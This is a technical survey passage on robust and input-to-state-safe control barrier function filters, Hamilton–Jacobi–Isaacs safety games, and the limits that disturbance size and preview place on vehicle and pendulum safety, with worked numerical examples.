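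A smaller ε reduces the possible violation but makes the filter brake earlier, even without a disturbance. The last column of the table gives the distance at which a vehicle holding 100 m/s starts to brake. Without extra margin, it would start at 225 m. The violations are for a vehicle with unlimited braking.

| ε | Violation, push of 5 m/s² | Violation, push of 10 m/s² | Violation, push of 20 m/s² | Braking starts at |
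|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 m | 25 m | 100 m | 231 m |
| 0.25 | 1.6 m | 6.3 m | 25 m | 250 m |
| 0.1 | 0.6 m | 2.5 m | 10 m | 288 m |

The performance loss can be much larger if the controller always adds the correction, as in a two-variable example from Alan and colleagues. With no correction or disturbance, the system settles at h = 1. Setting ε = 1 permits a violation of 2.25 for a disturbance of size 3 and moves the resting point to h = 2. Reducing ε to 0.1 cuts the permitted violation to 0.225, but the system then settles at h = 11, far from the nominal controller's target.

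Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou (2023), in *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control*, criticise the original controller on similar grounds. In the system with the limit x ≤ 2, the added command −x² is strongest when x is large and negative, far from the limit. Below x = −1 it outweighs the system's own tendency to return to zero, and x diverges towards minus infinity. Their alternative gives the controller an additional variable that grows without bound near the edge of the safe set, so the controller reacts strongly there and gently elsewhere.

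### Letting ε vary with the margin

Alan and colleagues address the problem by making ε a function of h. Their tunable version uses a small ε near the edge, where the vehicle needs protection, and a large one deep inside the safe set, where the extra margin only gets in the way. A convenient choice is

ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh)

with positive constants ε₀ and λ. The proof works as before provided that ε never decreases as h increases. The lowest value that h can reach is now the solution of h = −ε(h)δ²/(4α).

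In the two-variable example, ε₀ = e⁻² and λ = 2 permit a violation of about 0.20, slightly less than a constant ε = 0.1 permits, but the system settles at h = 1.43 instead of 11. In the wall example, ε₀ = 0.25 and λ = 0.02 per metre would let the vehicle hold 100 m/s until 228 m, only 3 m earlier than with no extra margin. A push of 10 m/s² could then cause a violation of at most 5.6 m. The drawback is a more abrupt correction, because the required margin rises quickly as h falls.

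One filter can therefore be more conservative than another with the same guarantee. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a simulated pendulum whose safe set is an ellipse of angles and rotation speeds. The disturbance was a torque of 0.75 N·m. A constant ε of 0.15 and a tunable one with ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 12 both guaranteed that the pendulum would stay in an ellipse about 5% larger in every direction. In the simulation, an ordinary CBF filter let the pendulum leave the safe set. Both input-to-state-safe filters kept it inside, but the tunable one let it come closer to the edge.

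The 2021 paper also simulated a truck following a vehicle that braked from 15 m/s to a stop. With the ordinary controller, the truck avoided a crash but left the safe set, and it still left the set with ε = 2.5. With ε = 1.5 it stayed inside but kept a longer gap even at constant speed, which in traffic would invite other drivers to cut in. The tunable version avoided both problems. Its parameters were chosen for this kind of scenario, so the result shows that a good setting exists but not how to find one in advance. The same group later tested the approach on a real truck.

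### When the controls reach their limits

None of these proofs limits the controls. Ming Li, Jin Chen and Dimos Dimarogonas take up the problem in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026). They define σ as the most that the limited controls can add to ḣ at a given state, and prove that some available command meets the tunable condition if and only if

ε(h) ≥ ‖L_g h‖²/(L_f h + α(h) + σ)

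The denominator must be positive. It measures how much control authority is left after the vehicle has met the ordinary barrier condition. If it is negative, even the ordinary condition has no solution, and changing ε cannot create one.

For the vehicle near the wall, the denominator is v/4 + h. At 100 m/s on the edge of the safe set, it equals 25 and ‖L_g h‖² is 6.25, so ε must be at least 0.25. With the table's safer-looking value of ε = 0.1, the brakes cannot satisfy the condition at 100 m/s when h is below 37.5 m. With the original margin h = d − v²/100, no finite ε works on the edge, because that margin already assumes full braking and the denominator is zero everywhere there. Input-to-state safety therefore needs spare control authority, just as a fixed worst-case bound does.

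Li and colleagues then prove that input limits do not change the bound on the violation if ε meets this inequality throughout the safe set and a sufficiently smooth controller satisfies both the barrier condition and the input limits. But they check the inequality only inside the safe set, while the guarantee covers a vehicle that may have left it. Outside the set, h is negative, so the barrier condition is stricter and the controls may saturate.

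In the wall example, suppose the vehicle is on the edge of the safe set, 125 m from the wall at 100 m/s, when a push of 20 m/s² begins. With ε = 0.25, the condition immediately requires more than 50 m/s² of braking, but the brakes can deliver only 50. Against the push, full braking slows the vehicle at 30 m/s², so it needs 167 m to stop. The violation reaches 42 m, although the formula's limit is 25 m. The limit holds for pushes up to 10 m/s², because full braking can then stop h from falling, but the graded guarantee no longer holds once the push exceeds this spare control authority.

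In the wall example, a designer cannot account for the missing braking by counting it as part of the disturbance, although the 2022 paper by Alan and colleagues lists saturation among the sources of disturbance. The shortfall depends on how much braking the filter demands, and the demand rises as h falls. As the vehicle slows down outside the safe set, the demand grows without limit, so no finite δ covers the shortfall.

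Li and colleagues choose ε₀ and λ by testing the inequality at sample points and solving a linear program. They tested the resulting filter in a car-following simulation with a disturbance of 1.2 m/s² and acceleration limits of −6 and 0.8 m/s². A filter with hand-picked constants sometimes exceeded these limits. Clipping its commands kept them within the limits, but the car then took a long time to match the speed of the vehicle ahead. The new filter stayed within the limits and kept the shortest gap.

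The comparison is not very informative about the gap because the hand-picked ε₀ was about eleven times smaller than the computed one and therefore required far more margin. The proof behind the sampling method also requires a sample near every safe state. The simulation assumed a spacing of 0.1 but used only 2,000 points to cover distances up to 60 m and two speeds up to 20 m/s. In those units, that spacing would require millions of points.

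### Whether the designer needs a disturbance bound

Proponents say a main advantage of input-to-state safety is that it doesn't require a known disturbance bound. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (Krstic, 2021) contrasts it with robust CBFs, which do require one, and *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (Lyu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction. The claim is correct as a statement about the filter's equations, since the barrier condition contains ε but not δ, and the filter can therefore run without a value for δ.

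Krstic's own filter takes the idea furthest by adding no margin while the vehicle is inside the safe set. Once h is negative, it allows for a disturbance that grows with the violation, following a function the designer chooses. For example, the filter near the wall might allow for a push of 4 m/s² when the vehicle is 1 m past the edge and 10 m/s² when it is 2.5 m past. In calm conditions, this filter is no more restrictive than one without a margin, and it also covers disturbances that do not enter through the controls. However, even a weak push can take the vehicle out of the safe set, and the theory again assumes unlimited controls.

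The designer again needs a disturbance bound, δ, when the vehicle has to respect a hard limit, such as the ground or another aircraft. The designer must then shrink the safe set until its enlarged version fits within the limit, as Alan and colleagues suggest. The required buffer is εδ²/(4α). Near the wall with ε = 0.25, the buffer is 6.25 m if the designer expects a push of 10 m/s² and 25 m for a push of 20 m/s². The 2022 paper by Alan and colleagues calls determining the disturbance bounds "an important step of the control design".

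With a constant ε, this route does not even save any conservatism. Subtracting the buffer from h changes the barrier condition to

L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −αh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε + εδ²/4

By the same completed square as before, the last two terms add up to at least ‖L_g h‖δ, which is the amount a robust CBF subtracts for a disturbance bound of δ. The buffered filter is therefore at least as strict as the robust one in every state. At 100 m/s with ε = 0.25 and a disturbance of 10 m/s², it starts braking at 256 m, compared with 250 m for the robust filter. A tunable ε can relax the condition away from the edge of the safe set, but the designer still has to size the buffer for some δ.

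The designer can estimate how far the system could violate the limit if δ turns out to be too small. Suppose the buffer near the wall allows for 10 m/s² and an opponent produces 20 m/s². With strong enough brakes, the vehicle would go at most 25 − 6.25 = 18.75 m past the hard limit. This may be an acceptable risk for a soft limit, such as a preferred separation between aircraft, but not when the limit is the ground.

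In practice, designers often choose the filter parameters by tuning. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, treat the mismatch between a simplified model and the full robot as the disturbance and choose conservative parameters to cover it. This still requires some idea of how large the mismatch can get.

The guarantee also depends on how the disturbance enters the system, not only on its size. Lyu and colleagues note that an input-to-state-safe controller handles a disturbance added to the command, but not an error that multiplies it, as weak brakes do. Their modified controller tolerates any multiplying factor of one half or more, but uses more control effort.

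### The name and its origins

The "input" in input-to-state safety is the disturbance. The term comes from input-to-state stability, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989 to describe how far a disturbance can push a stable system from its resting point. Muhammad Romdlony and Bayu Jayawardhana extended the idea to safety in 2016, in terms of staying away from a set of unsafe states. In 2018, Kolathaya and Ames restated it in terms of staying near a safe set, which made it fit the CBF framework.

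Krstic objects to the name "input-to-state safety" because control engineers usually use "input" for the command, and he proposes "disturbance-to-state safety" instead. The new name has not replaced the old one, which still appears in a 2025 paper by Lyu and colleagues that Krstic co-authored. He traces the property to work he published with Matt Bement in 2006 on non-overshooting control, which steers a system to a limit without crossing it. Their controllers already kept any overshoot proportional to the disturbance.

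## Safety computed as a game against the disturbance

Robust and input-to-state-safe filters both need a suitable function h, but a hand-designed h often covers only some of the states from which the vehicle could stay safe. The designer can instead compute h by treating the disturbance as an opponent in a game, solving the game before the vehicle sets off, and storing the solution for the filter to look up.

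### The game and its equation

Let ℓ(x) be the margin in state x, such as the distance to a wall, with negative values for failure. Unlike a CBF, ℓ does not have to account for how hard the vehicle can brake or turn, so it is easy to write down. The score of the game is the smallest margin the vehicle ever reaches, which the controller tries to maximise and the opponent tries to minimise. The value function V(x) is the score when both play perfectly from state x.

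Suppose that time passes in steps and that F(x, u, w) is the next state after command u and disturbance w. Oh and colleagues use the Isaacs equation, named after Rufus Isaacs, a founder of the theory of pursuit games:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_w V(F(x, u, w)) }

V(F(x, u, w)) is the score from the next state onwards. For a given command, min_w selects the disturbance that makes this score worst, and max_u selects the command with the best worst case. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that result and the current margin, so the score counts the present as well as the future. Without the outer minimum, a vehicle that had already hit the wall could still get a good score.

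For continuous motion, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, use the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

min{ ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V·ẋ } = 0

At every state, neither term is negative and at least one is zero. If the first is zero, the current margin is the smallest the vehicle will reach. Otherwise the smallest margin comes later, and V stays constant along the path as long as the controller and the disturbance both play optimally.

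### Three passes over a small grid

In a simple example, a vehicle is d cells from a wall and moves at v cells per step. In each step the controller can reduce the speed by 0, 1 or 2, and the opponent can then increase it by 0 or 1. The speed cannot fall below zero. The vehicle then moves forward by its new speed. The margin is ℓ = d, and the vehicle has crashed if d is negative.

The computation starts with V = ℓ, as if every vehicle that has not crashed were safe. Each pass then evaluates the right side of the Isaacs equation at every state, using the values from the previous pass.

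The state with 5 cells left at speed 4 starts with V = 5. If the controller brakes by 2, the worst push leaves the vehicle at speed 3 with 2 cells left. Braking by 1 leaves 1 cell at worst, and not braking leaves none. The controller therefore brakes by 2, and V falls to 2 in the first pass. For the state with 2 cells left at speed 3, V falls from 2 to 0 in the first pass and to −1 in the second. So V for the original state falls to 0 in the second pass and to −1 in the third, which marks that state as unsafe.

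In this table, each number is the pass in which a state becomes unsafe:

| Speed | 0 cells left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | safe |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The unsafe states spread outward from the wall, furthest at high speed. A fourth pass changes none of the values, which have converged to V = d − v(v − 1)/2. The number in each cell is also the number of steps the opponent needs to cause a crash. If the vehicle starts 5 cells from the wall at speed 4, the worst pushes leave it 2 cells away after the first step and 0 after the second, and it hits the wall in the third.

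If the opponent never pushed, only 3 of these 28 states would be unsafe instead of 10, and the filter would rule out the other seven unnecessarily.

### What the opponent is assumed to know

In max_u min_w, the opponent chooses w after the controller has committed to u, which Oh and colleagues call an informational advantage. In continuous time, the opponent may use everything the controller has done up to the present moment, but nothing it will do later. The controller does not see the current disturbance, so the filter does not need to measure it.

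The order in which the players move can decide the game. Suppose a vehicle dodges one cell left or right, an interceptor also moves one cell left or right, and they collide if they choose the same side. Whichever moves second sees the other's choice and always wins, so the vehicle escapes if it moves second and is hit if it moves first.

For many vehicles, this advantage disappears as the time steps shrink. When the command and the disturbance enter the equation of motion as separate terms, the rate of change of V is

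∇V·f(x) + ∇V·g(x)u + ∇V·p(x)w

The best u then does not depend on w, and the worst w does not depend on u, so it makes no difference which is chosen first. Fisac and colleagues note that this property, known as Isaacs' condition, holds for their model. It also usually holds for two aircraft, because each pilot controls only their own aircraft. It can fail when the disturbance multiplies the command. For example, an attacker who can reverse the sign of each steering command gains a great deal from seeing the command first.

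A real opponent knows less than the game assumes. An enemy pilot observes the aircraft through sensors with some delay and can detect a command only after the aircraft responds. The guarantee still holds against such a pilot, though the filter may be stricter than necessary.

### The largest set that any filter can certify

The states with V ≥ 0 form the maximal robust safe set. If V(x) ≥ 0, the equation implies that some command keeps V from falling in the next step, whatever the disturbance. By repeating this choice, the controller keeps V non-negative forever. Since the margin ℓ is never smaller than V, the vehicle never fails. If V(x) < 0, then for every choice of commands, some disturbance eventually makes the margin negative.

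From any state with V < 0, the disturbance can force a failure without exceeding its bound, so a robust CBF or any other certificate that classifies such a state as safe is wrong. No filter that assumes the same vehicle model, control limits, disturbance bound and definition of failure can therefore guarantee safety from any state with V < 0.

Oh and colleagues solved the Isaacs equation on a grid to compute this set for an inverted pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright, and compared it with the set from a valid robust CBF they derived by hand. The disturbance can produce at most a tenth of the angular acceleration that the motor can. For a pendulum passing through upright, the hand-made function certifies speeds of up to about 0.98 radians per second. Integrating the equation of motion under full opposing torque and the worst disturbance shows that the motor can recover from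 about 3.0 radians per second. The hand-made function is so cautious because it assumes that the motor can slow the pendulum no faster at upright than at 60 degrees, where gravity opposes the motor most.

A hand-made function can also match the value of the game exactly. In the earlier wall example, the margin h = d − v²/80 is the distance left after full braking against the worst push, which is the value of the game with ℓ = d. The robust filter in that example therefore already protected the maximal set. This game takes only a few lines of algebra to solve because the motion is one-dimensional and the best manoeuvre is obvious.

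Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, point out a technical exception on the edge of the set, where an opponent who reacts instantly may push a vehicle across. The controller can keep this excursion arbitrarily small over any finite time, but may be unable to reduce it to zero. A small buffer in ℓ covers this case.

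### Using the value function as a barrier

The value function V gives a switching filter. The filter passes the nominal command if V will stay non-negative under the worst disturbance, and otherwise applies the command that maximises the worst-case V.

Oh and colleagues prove that V is itself a robust CBF in discrete time, which allows a gentler correction. At each step the filter finds the command closest to the nominal one that satisfies

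min_w V(F(x, u, w)) ≥ β(V(x))

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. It plays the role that α plays in continuous time. Some available command always satisfies this condition in the safe set, because the best command keeps V from falling at all.

On the small grid, β(r) = r/2 lets the vehicle lose at most half of V in each step. If the nominal command is to hold speed 3, the filters brake by these amounts:

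| Cells left | V | Switching filter | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The switching filter goes from no braking to full braking within one cell. The barrier filter starts braking at 16 cells and brakes by 1 until 9 cells. Both protect the same safe set, so the barrier filter's smoother correction restricts some manoeuvres inside the set without excluding any safe states.

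*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) builds the gradual correction into the game in continuous time. The margin s seconds ahead is multiplied by e^(γs), for a constant γ ≥ 0. The controller tries to raise the smallest of these weighted margins, and the disturbance tries to lower it. With γ = 0.5 per second, the margin 2 seconds ahead is multiplied by 2.7, so the margin can fall from 100 m to 37 m in that time without lowering the smallest weighted margin. The value of this game, B, is called a robust control barrier-value function. Its safe set is the same for every γ, because multiplying a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign.

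The filter then requires

Ḃ ≥ −γB

for the worst disturbance, which is the robust barrier condition with α(B) = γB. For the equation of motion used so far, the filter again solves a quadratic program, which has a solution within linear control limits wherever B has a gradient. The hand-made margins in the earlier sections could leave the filter with no available command, and this construction removes that problem.

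The constant γ determines how quickly the vehicle may approach danger. With γ = 0, the filter is as strict as early methods that required ḣ ≥ 0 at every state. In a simulation by Choi and colleagues, the disturbance made a vehicle with a maximum acceleration of 0.5 drift at up to 0.2 units of distance per second. They tried γ = 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and the vehicle reached its target only with γ = 0.5.

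They also simulated a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. It had to pass an obstacle and reach a goal within a fixed time. A barrier-value function for that period let the car reach the goal, whereas a barrier that guaranteed safety forever kept the car safe but prevented it from getting there. The shorter guarantee permits more because it doesn't cover what happens afterwards. When the period ends, the car may no longer be able to avoid a crash, so a designer has to choose a period that ends with the car somewhere safe.

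### Kinks and other irregularities

A value function often has kinks, for example at states where escaping to the left and to the right are equally good. A function with kinks cannot be an ordinary CBF, which must have a gradient everywhere. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert, 2025) relaxes this requirement. At a kink, the barrier condition must hold with the slope of every smooth function that touches the barrier function h from above. For h = 1 − |x|, which peaks at zero, these slopes are all the values from −1 to 1. No smooth function can touch h from above at a valley-shaped kink, so the condition holds there automatically.

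They prove that a continuous function is a viscosity CBF exactly when it gives the two guarantees for which engineers use CBFs. From any state where the function is positive, some sequence of commands keeps the vehicle in the set and limits how fast it approaches the edge. The functions with this property are also exactly those whose barrier-value function does not change with the length of the game. (For this comparison they replace negative values with zero.)

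Designers can also combine viscosity CBFs that use the same α by taking their pointwise maximum. If one certifies the states from which a left turn is safe and another certifies those from which a right turn is safe, the maximum certifies both sets.

These proofs cover only systems without disturbances. They show that suitable commands exist but don't provide a filter that finds them at a kink. Choi and colleagues (2021) suggest using a generalised gradient at such points.

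Long time horizons cause further difficulties. Choi and colleagues warned in a 2023 paper that as the game gets longer, the growing weights can make B discontinuous or infinitely large. Even without weights, the equation can have several solutions. In the discrete version, any constant below every possible margin satisfies the Isaacs equation, although using it as V would classify every state as unsafe. The computation on the small grid avoided this false solution by starting from V = ℓ.

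Their alternative works outward from a region that the vehicle should be free to use. They compute the set of states that the vehicle can reach only by passing through this region, assuming that the controller acts to shrink the set and the disturbance acts to enlarge it. The value function of this game is bounded, continuous and unique. A smooth function that satisfies a related inequality is a robust CBF, and its safe set contains all these states. However, the method aims for a small safe set around the chosen region, so it gives up the main advantage of the original game, which is finding the largest safe set.

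### The cost of the grid

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang and colleagues solved the game without a disturbance for a small car on a race track, using its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. Their grid had 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million. Halving the spacing in every direction would multiply the number of points by 32. The time steps would also have to be half as long to keep the computation stable, so the work would increase about 64-fold. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables.

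Air combat exceeds this limit. Even a simple model of two aircraft has eight variables: three for relative position, one for relative heading, and a speed and climb angle for each aircraft. With 50 points per variable, the grid has 39 trillion points. Storing one four-byte number at each would take about 156 terabytes, before adding roll, fuel or the effect of altitude on engine power. Designers can sometimes split a system into loosely connected parts or use a simpler model. Neural networks can approximate the solution for larger systems, but without the exact guarantee.

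A simple limit such as a minimum altitude needs less storage. A model with altitude, speed, climb angle and bank angle has only four variables, or 6.25 million grid points at the same resolution. A designer could therefore solve the game for the altitude limit and use another method for the opponent, but would then have to check that the two filters never require incompatible commands.

Even an exact solution is correct only for the assumed model and disturbance bound. On the small grid, the state with 6 cells left at speed 4 is safe against a push of 1 per step. Against a push of 2, the brakes cannot slow the vehicle at all, and it hits the wall in the second step. A new bound also changes the whole value function, so the designer has to solve the game again or store solutions for several bounds in advance. A robust CBF filter can instead change w̄ in its condition during operation, as long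 as h remains valid.

Fisac and colleagues show that the safety guarantee can hold even if the bound is wrong in some places. For any non-negative number c, the controller can keep a vehicle that starts in the region V ≥ c inside that region. The vehicle can leave only by crossing the surface V = c, so the guarantee holds if the real disturbance stays within the bound on that surface. If a designer has underestimated the gusts close to the ground but the bound is correct wherever V equals 50 m, a filter that intervenes at 50 m is still safe. The designer has to know where the bound can be trusted, which is more realistic for gusts than for an opponent whose aircraft may be more agile than expected at any distance.

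## The largest disturbance a filter can tolerate

As the disturbance bound w̄ increases, the maximal robust safe set shrinks, and beyond some value of w̄ it becomes empty. That value depends mainly on the vehicle's control authority.

### Measuring conservatism

One measure of a filter's conservatism is the share of safe states it gives up. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (Liu and Ozay, 2021) compares two safe sets either by size or by the range of commands each permits in a given state. The two comparisons agree when one safe set contains the other, because the larger set then permits every command the smaller one permits in the states they share.

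When the safe set is hard to compute, researchers can count how many safe actions the filter rejects. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) does this for filters that estimate safety from a learned model's internal representation. One version rejected between 4% and 28% of safe actions, depending on how strictly it was calibrated. At a calibration level of 0.02, it rejected 14–18% in most calibration runs, while a filter with a less suitable representation rejected 26–34%.

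A second measure is how often and how far the filter changes commands. Frequency alone can mislead. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026), a pilot shares control with an automatic assistant that may be faulty. The filter was active 67–100% of the time in the fault scenarios, yet the tracking error stayed within 14% of the pilot's error when controlling alone. Without the filter, the faults raised the error by 8–77%.

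The size of the changes is more informative, but making the smallest change now can force larger ones later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of future corrections to an ordinary CBF filter and keeps the original barrier conditions. In 100 collision-avoidance cases, this cut the average intervention effort by about half. Much of the ordinary filter's intervention in these cases was therefore avoidable, though the theory does not guarantee an improvement in other problems.

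The third measure, lost task success, is closest to what a pilot cares about. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares ways a robot can respond when its filter detects danger. Backing away preserved substantially more task success than holding still. Making the smallest possible change to the command left considerably more risk because the payload stayed near the hazard, and it didn't measurably improve task success.

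In the same study, three rules for detecting danger gave very different results at small fixed safety margins, but their trade-offs between safety and task success were similar across a range of margins. A filter can therefore look less conservative just because its designer chose a smaller margin, so comparisons have to account for margins.

### Braking against a stronger push

In the wall example, let a be the vehicle's greatest braking and w̄ the strongest push towards the wall. At worst, full braking slows the vehicle at a − w̄, so from speed v it needs a distance of

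v²/(2(a − w̄))

The table uses v = 100 m/s and a = 50 m/s². Its last column gives the share of all combinations of distance (up to 1,000 m) and speed (up to 100 m/s) from which the vehicle may be unable to stop.

| w̄/a | Distance needed | Share of states lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 m | 3% |
| 0.1 | 111 m | 4% |
| 0.5 | 200 m | 7% |
| 0.8 | 500 m | 17% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 m | 33% |

Raising the ratio from 0 to 0.1 adds 11 m to the distance, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 500 m. Errors in the bound also have a larger effect on the distance as the ratio grows. A designer who raises the ratio from 0.9 to 0.95 as a precaution doubles the distance again, to 2,000 m.

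At w̄ = a, the push cancels the brakes and the vehicle keeps its speed. If the push is stronger, the vehicle accelerates towards the wall even under full braking. No distance is then sufficient, so no filter can guarantee safety.

This conclusion assumes the push can last indefinitely. Suppose instead that the push equals the full braking power but can last no more than two seconds in total. At worst, the vehicle travels 200 m without slowing down and then needs 100 m to stop, so 300 m is enough. Limiting how long a disturbance lasts can therefore make a guarantee possible when limiting only its size cannot.

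### A pendulum already loaded by gravity

The vehicle near the wall can use all its braking power against the push and its own speed. Many systems must spend part of their control authority on other forces. The inverted pendulum on which Oh and colleagues compared safe sets follows

θ̈ = 10 sin θ + u/2 + (F/2) cos θ

where θ is the angle from upright. Gravity contributes 10 sin θ, the motor command u lies between −20 and 20, and F is a disturbing force of at most F̄. As before, the pendulum must stay within 60 degrees of upright.

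To hold the pendulum at angle θ, the motor must balance gravity and the worst force together. The most it can contribute is 20/2 = 10, which gives the condition

10 sin θ + (F̄/2) cos θ ≤ 10

At 60 degrees, gravity takes 8.66 of the available 10 and leaves 1.34. The force contributes F̄/4 there, so the motor can hold the pendulum only if F̄ is at most 5.36. For larger bounds, solving the condition for θ gives the largest angle that the motor can hold:

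θ = 90° − 2 arctan(F̄/20)

For F̄ = 10, the angle is 36.9 degrees. There sin θ = 0.6 and cos θ = 0.8, so gravity accounts for 6 and the force for 4. At F̄ = 20, the angle is zero.

The table gives the greatest recoverable speed at upright for several force bounds, calculated as before. The same calculation at other angles gives the area of the maximal robust safe set on a plot of angle against speed.

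| Force bound F̄ | Largest angle held | Greatest speed at upright | Area of the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 3.3 rad/s | 100% |
| 2 | 60° | 3.0 rad/s | 93% |
| 5.36 | 60° | 2.5 rad/s | 79% |
| 10 | 37° | 1.7 rad/s | 55% |
| 15 | 16° | 0.8 rad/s | 30% |

The area includes states beyond the largest angle held if the pendulum is already swinging back fast enough.

A force of 5.36 is 27% of what the motor can counter at upright, but it uses up the entire reserve at 60 degrees. A designer should therefore compare the disturbance with the control authority left in the most demanding state, because comparing it with the actuator's full strength can be far too optimistic.

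### When no controller can succeed

For linear systems, a formula can show that the disturbance is too large without computing a safe set. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, consider a system that moves in steps:

x_next = Ax + Bu + w

The controller observes the state x but must choose u before observing the disturbance w. The question is whether any policy can keep x within a given set forever.

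Their main idea is to look at the system along one direction at a time. Along suitable directions, called left eigenvectors of A, a single number ξ describes the motion:

ξ_next = λξ + v + ω

Here v is the effect of the control and ω is the effect of the disturbance. Without either, a deviation is multiplied by the eigenvalue λ in each step. In the simplest case, λ is positive, ξ must stay between −x̄ and x̄, v can range from −ū to ū, and ω can range from −w̄ to w̄.

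Over k steps, the disturbance pushes k times. The controller can respond to only k − 1 of these pushes, because it sees the last one too late. Earlier pushes have more time to grow, so each carries a power of λ. No policy can keep ξ in range for k steps if

x̄ + ū(1 + λ + … + λ^(k−2)) < w̄(1 + λ + … + λ^(k−1))

The left side is the available room plus everything the control can contribute, and the right side is everything the disturbance can contribute. If λ is at least 1 and the permitted range is wide enough (λx̄ > ū), then for large k the condition becomes

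w̄ > ū/λ

For example, if deviations grow by 20% per step, a disturbance of more than 83% of the control authority defeats every policy. This limit does not depend on the size of the permitted range x̄. In a stable system, where λ is less than 1, the disturbance defeats every policy if w̄ > ū + (1 − λ)x̄. A larger range raises this limit because the system's tendency to return to the centre is stronger further out.

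The formula also shows that a filter tolerates smaller disturbances when it updates less often. Near upright, a deviation of the pendulum grows by a factor of e^(√10 T) in T seconds. If the filter updates ten times a second, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.37 between updates, and no policy can withstand a force bound above 14.6, although the motor's nominal limit is 20. At a hundred updates a second, the largest tolerable force bound is 19.4.

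The proof uses a set's support function, which measures how far the set extends in a given direction. This lets Trodden and colleagues treat sets of any convex shape. They also derive conditions for negative eigenvalues, where the state alternates between two sides, and for complex ones, where it rotates.

In the first example, the control ranges from −0.5 to 1 and the eigenvalues are 1.2 and −1.5. The disturbance can change each of the two state variables by up to α per step. According to the formulas, no policy can tolerate α above 0.29 for the first eigenvalue or above 0.53 for the second. The limit is lower for 1.2, the slower instability, because the control has little effect in that direction.

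The second example is a double integrator, which describes a vehicle's position and speed. Both must stay between −5 and 5, and the disturbance acts through the same channel as the control. The formula shows that if the disturbance is 1.9 times as strong as the control, no policy can keep the vehicle in range for more than a few steps. A disturbance 1.11 times as strong can force it out of range within ten steps, and any disturbance stronger than the control can do so over a long time. An exhaustive search found that the true limit is slightly lower than the formula's.

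The conditions are sufficient for failure but not necessary, so a disturbance below the calculated limit may still be too large. In the examples, the calculated limit is sometimes close to the exact one and sometimes well above it.

The analysis also provides an attack strategy. An opponent who can see each command could cancel it with an equally large disturbance. In an unstable system, a smaller disturbance is enough if the opponent always pushes at full strength in the direction in which ξ already deviates. This attack requires knowing the state but not the current command.

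### Seeing disturbances in advance

A controller that knows the next few disturbances can prepare for them. Engineers call this knowledge "preview". For example, a car's camera can detect the curvature of the road ahead, and sensors on a wind turbine can measure an approaching gust.

Liu and Ozay calculate its value for the one-variable system above with λ greater than 1. If the controller sees p disturbances in advance, including the current one, it can tolerate

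w̄ ≤ λ^(p−1) ū

provided that the state may range over at least (ū + w̄)/(λ − 1) on each side. Without preview, p is zero and the limit is ū/λ, the same value as in the work by Trodden and colleagues. With λ = 1.2 and ū = 1, the limits are:

| Disturbances seen in advance | Tolerable bound | Room that suffices on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 15 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 31 |

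The controller can withstand a disturbance stronger than its own maximum input because it moves the state to the opposite side before the disturbance arrives. The instability then supplies most of the force opposing the disturbance. A vehicle near a wall has no such instability, so if the disturbance exceeds the braking force and never stops, the vehicle hits the wall however early the filter receives information about the disturbance.

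In another example, preview helps only up to a point. The system has ten state variables arranged in a chain. At each step, every value moves one place along the chain, and the controller sets only the value that enters at the end. Every value must stay between −1 and 1, and each move can add a disturbance of up to c. The control input has no limit.

Without preview, a value may collect ten unknown disturbances on its way through the chain. The controller can do no better than enter zero, so 10c must not exceed 1 and the tolerable bound is 0.1. Each step of preview removes one unknown disturbance from the sum:

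| Steps of preview | Largest tolerable c |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 6 or more | 0.222 |

Preview beyond six steps does not raise the largest tolerable c above 2/9. Even if the controller knows every disturbance, it can choose only the value that enters the chain and cannot correct it later. Between the first and last places in the chain, nine disturbances can shift that value by up to 9c in one direction. The permitted range has a width of 2, so 9c must not exceed 2, regardless of the amount of preview or control strength.

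Liu and Ozay also simulated a car at 30 m/s that had to stay within 0.9 m of the lane's centre while the road curved. From one starting state, a controller with five steps of preview stayed in the lane, while one that used the safe set without preview left it at the second step. They chose that starting state because only the larger safe set, the one with preview, contained it, so the simulation shows that preview can help but not how often it would.

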